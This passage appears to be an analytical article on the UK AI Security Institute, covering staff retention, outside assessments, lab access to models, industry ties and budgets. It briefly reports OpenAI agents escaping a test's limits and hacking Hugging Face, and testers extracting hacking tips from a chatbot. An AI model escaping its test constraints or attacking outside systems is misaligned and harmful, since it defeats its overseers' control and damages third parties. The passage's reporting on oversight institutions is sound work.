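AISI has not published a turnover rate, and it is not known where most leavers went. Irving, Krueger and Beaumont did not leave for labs, but they are too few and too senior to show where ordinary researchers and engineers went. A lab could more easily hire those staff back by offering a higher salary.

AISI gave its total staff as around 250 in a job advert from March 2026 and approximately 200 in one from June. This is weak evidence that people were leaving in large numbers, because both figures are round and the institute may have counted differently each time. The fact that its leaders made retention a priority is better evidence that they were worried about losing people. The 15 senior appointments from 2025 run out in 2027, and AISI will then have to find a way to keep those people or replace them.

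## Outside assessments of the institute as a model for government

Most outside assessors agree that AISI built an expert team unusually fast for part of a ministry. They disagree about how much that team can achieve while the labs decide which models it sees and whether to act on its findings. Whether AISI is a good model for another government therefore depends on whether that government wants a way to hire experts or a way to protect the public from AI.

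### Who judged it, and on what evidence

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described AISI as the most advanced programme inside any government for evaluating AI risks, but found that the institute had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI safer. AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The article quoted Leung, Irving and Hogarth, and relied on unnamed people who knew about the government's private dealings with the labs.

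The New York Times was more favourable in the May 2026 article that The Star republished. It called the institute's work "a blueprint for other governments" and noted that the Trump administration was considering somewhat similar rules for vetting AI models. Its main example was Australia, which opened an AI security centre in 2026, a year after Leung went there to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen, of a think tank at the University of Sydney, told the newspaper that AISI had become a template, though she had helped organise Leung's visit. The Australian example shows that another government wanted a similar body, but it is too recent to show whether Australia can build one as good.

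The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reached a mixed verdict on the institute in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). Its inquiry drew on more than 100 written submissions and 33 witnesses, but it covered the whole of AI policy, and AISI took up one chapter. The committee praised the "impressive and growing team" and urged the next government to let the institute keep recruiting the people it needed. It cited AISI's own progress reports for its account of where the staff came from, so its praise does not independently confirm those reports. The committee was also worried that the labs were not giving AISI their unreleased models.

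The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies AI and society, has been the most persistent critic. For *Safety first?* (2024), its researchers spoke to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations or on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals. They looked at AISI "as a model for other jurisdictions" and concluded that AISI's approach was failing to provide assurance that AI systems were safe. By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute considered AISI's technical capacity world-class, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute still objected that AISI relied on AI companies' cooperation and had no connection to any regulator that could act on its findings.

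Several of the warmest assessments come from people who helped to build the institute. In *The Codemakers*, Bektimirova interviewed Herbie Bradley, a former member of the technical staff, about what AISI can teach governments about state capacity. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), quotes Bradley attributing the institute's success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". Clifford, the vice-chair of the first advisory board, remarked in Schneider's interview *Matt Clifford* on how much of an outlier Britain had been in starting to build state capacity in AI. Both men know the institute well, but they also have a stake in its reputation. The CEPA commentary has a further weakness because its writer was on a Google policy fellowship and AISI tests Google's models.

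### The case for the model

AISI's supporters can point to its testing as well as its hiring. By January 2025 it had tested at least three frontier models before their public launch: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, as TIME first reported, Google's Gemini Ultra. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

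That episode greatly improved the institute's standing abroad. Olson (2026) argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) called AISI the anchor of Britain's leading role in international discussions of AI in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. They also wrote that an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people had "spun up around AISI". They gave no evidence that the institute caused this growth, which would be a surprisingly large effect for an organisation of about 250 people.

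Some evidence has since emerged on the question TIME left open in January 2025. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before the model's release in 2025. If so, the tests made at least one widely used product safer. But OpenAI might have found some of the flaws without AISI's help, and fixing known flaws does not show that a model has no others. In May 2026, AISI's testers needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

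The institute also outlasted the government that created it. Sunak, its main political supporter, lost the general election in July 2024, and Labour kept the institute and most of its leaders. TIME suggested that stability might become AISI's main attraction for researchers, because Donald Trump's election had put the future of its American counterpart in doubt. The American institute also survived, under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

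### Access that depends on the labs

The most serious objection is that AISI sees only what the labs agree to show it. The arrangement began in May 2023, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street and got each to promise access to new models before release. In June he announced that they had committed to "early or priority access", but officials had negotiated only the wording and had not settled what kind of access it would be or whose computers the tests would run on.

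TIME reported that over the following weeks the government asked for the models' weights, the parameters a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and study its internal workings. The labs regarded them as their most valuable intellectual property and refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and conceded in private that asking had been a mistake.

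The two sides compromised on the remaining terms. The labs agreed not to log AISI's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, which addressed the concern that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. AISI's staff agreed not to type classified information into the companies' systems.

In early 2025 the institute lacked the expertise and infrastructure to examine the weights of frontier models, so it could not yet have used the access it had given up. Officials also decided that they could not risk antagonising the labs, and this episode is often read as proof of the government's weakness. Irving told the magazine that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it came to need the weights.

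The weaker promise was also slow to take effect. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI to test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to name any company that had refused and to explain why. Ministers were still reluctant to give such details in January 2026, when an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AISI, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Parliament therefore has no regular way to check how well the voluntary system is working.

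One reply to the objection is that the labs have selfish reasons to cooperate. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025, made this argument in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). He said that outside testing lets a company claim that it is not grading its own homework, and may protect it from liability if its AI later causes a disaster. He knew of no company that had left the American voluntary scheme by the time he departed.

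Reich's argument explains why access improved after 2024 without any new law. It is less reassuring about a test that would delay a valuable product, because the company would then have an interest in not cooperating. Even a cooperative company can withhold a lot. AISI's researchers, for example, do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. As GovInsider points out, some risks also appear only once companies and public bodies are using a model, and early access cannot catch those.

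Britain's access to AI models may depend on the US government as well as on the labs. In July 2026 MPs warned that recent American restrictions on some models, including Anthropic's, showed the risk of relying on allies for important technology, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. Bradley described AISI's partnership with the US government as "very robust", and thought its strength came from the two countries' long-standing intelligence alliance. Few other governments have such a relationship with the US.

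Labour promised the obvious remedy, a law. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they considered critical to its power and independence. Two months later, ministers agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said they would consult on it shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). But in *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* in October 2025, Narayan still described AISI's work as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers.

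The question became more urgent in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Supporters of a law disagree about who should hold the new powers. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted both AISI and the regulators of particular industries to be able to demand access to models and block dangerous releases. By 2026 it favoured a dedicated AI regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation GovAI, also proposes a new regulator, with flexible rules for the most advanced AI. A separate regulator would let AISI's researchers stay on good terms with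 the labs while someone else enforced the rules. But it would be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, well above AISI's budget.

### Close ties to the industry

AISI tests the products of companies that used to employ some of its staff and may employ them again. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the officials who oversee it. The committee called for stronger governance and transparency measures in both DSIT and AISI. At the time, the terms on which Hogarth had given up his AI investments were still secret.

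People move in both directions between government and AI companies. Clifford, who had helped to oversee AISI's early work, had by September 2026 taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic, one of the companies AISI tests. Onwurah's letter objected that he meant to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the public research funder. Her complaint was about that agency, not AISI.

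The community of experts is small. Paul Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and then joined the US institute to run its testing. Transformer reported that the UK and US governments agreed in autumn 2025 to exchange staff between their institutes. Such exchanges spread skills quickly, but they may also give the institutes the same blind spots.

These ties were hard to avoid. Almost nobody outside the labs had worked on frontier AI in 2023, so a government that refused to hire former lab employees would have had to spend years training its own experts. CEPA argued that recruiting from DeepMind and other labs also helped AISI gain the companies' trust. That is plausible, but it strengthens the case for disclosure, because the same relationships that give AISI access could also make it lenient. There is no public evidence that AISI has been lenient with a company, but such evidence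 would be hard to find because many of its results are unpublished.

### The turn to security

Reich saw the institute's renaming in February 2025 as only a change of branding. He was wrong about bias, which ministers had removed from the institute's work, but much of the research programme continued. For example, the AI Security Institute still studies how to make society more resilient as AI spreads.

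Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, had a different concern (Khlaaf 2025). The institute had partnered with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory while AI companies were seeking military work. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate the risks of military uses of AI. However, she warned that superficial checks could wrongly suggest that military systems were ready, and argued that evaluators must be insulated from partnerships with industry. AISI works closely with AI companies, which makes that standard difficult to meet.

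A narrow remit may also have protected the institute. Reich thought the American body's focus on national security would help it survive the change of president, since a Republican administration had as much reason to fear biological weapons and cyber-attacks as a Democratic one. The same reasoning applies to Britain, where Conservative and Labour ministers could both support work on those threats. A government that copies AISI in its present form would still need other experts to deal with discrimination or unsafe consumer products.

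### Money, pay, mission or access

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets may mix yearly funding with multi-year totals. TIME set AISI's £100 million ($127 million) against an American budget about a tenth as large, but the £100 million was the Taskforce's initial funding and not necessarily a yearly budget. The New York Times gave a British total of £360 million (about $480 million), 48 times the roughly $10 million it gave for the American body in 2026, but the British total almost certainly covers several years. AISI now receives £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, which is almost nine times the American figure.

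Little of that money can be going on high salaries. If 100 technical staff all earned the top ordinary salary of £145,000, their pay and pensions would cost under £17 million a year, about a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover other staff, grants and running costs. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it lists separately from its budget. Another government could match AISI's pay fairly cheaply if its civil service rules allowed such exceptions, but it would find the computing harder to match.

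The US institute showed early on what could be done without much money. Congress never authorised or funded it, so the Commerce Department paid for it out of what Reich called "couch change". It still recruited Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and secured agreements for early access from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. But it had only about 20 to 25 people that summer, while AISI had more than 30 researchers, not counting other staff. Reich cost the government nothing, because an American law let Stanford keep paying him while he worked there as a federal employee. Such loans are one way around low public pay, though they would make the problem of outside ties worse.

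The comparison suggests that a government can attract a few leading researchers because the work is important, but needs a large budget to build a big team around them. Neither institute could match the labs' pay, so pay alone explains little about recruitment. The British allowance probably mattered most for people who wanted to join but could not have accepted an ordinary civil service salary.

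Access to models is partly a result of AISI's expertise. Sunak obtained the labs' promises in 2023, when DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, but most of the labs did not keep them until the team was much larger. Expertise does not fully explain this, because other pressures were growing at the same time, including the safety pledges that companies made in Seoul. The US government had less need to prove itself, because most of the leading labs are American. By May 2026 it had also persuaded Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI to give it early access, despite its small testing budget. Once a lab cooperates, access to its models gives researchers another reason to join. Access to ministers is also a reason to join, and Irving promoted it in *Reflections on AISI* when he was looking for a successor.

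Bradley lists political will first, and the explanation should probably start there. Sunak's backing produced the money, the promises of access and the freedom to hire outside the usual rules. A government whose leader took no interest would struggle to get any of them. Later prime ministers could also provide that backing, as Keir Starmer and then Burnham did by keeping the institute going. Burnham's government has used the approach again for its new AI Taskforce. According to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, the Cabinet Office cited the lesson of the Vaccine Taskforce, that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the prime minister" can achieve extraordinary results.

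Other countries can copy the pay allowance, the hiring exemptions and the direct line to the country's leader, but they will find it harder to get AISI's access to unreleased models. A lab that will show an unreleased model to two governments may not show it to fifteen. Countries including Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore already have similar institutes, and CEPA warned that companies could soon face a patchwork of overlapping tests. Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the whole world. A smaller country may do better to hire a few experts who can understand and question AISI's findings than to build a full testing institute.
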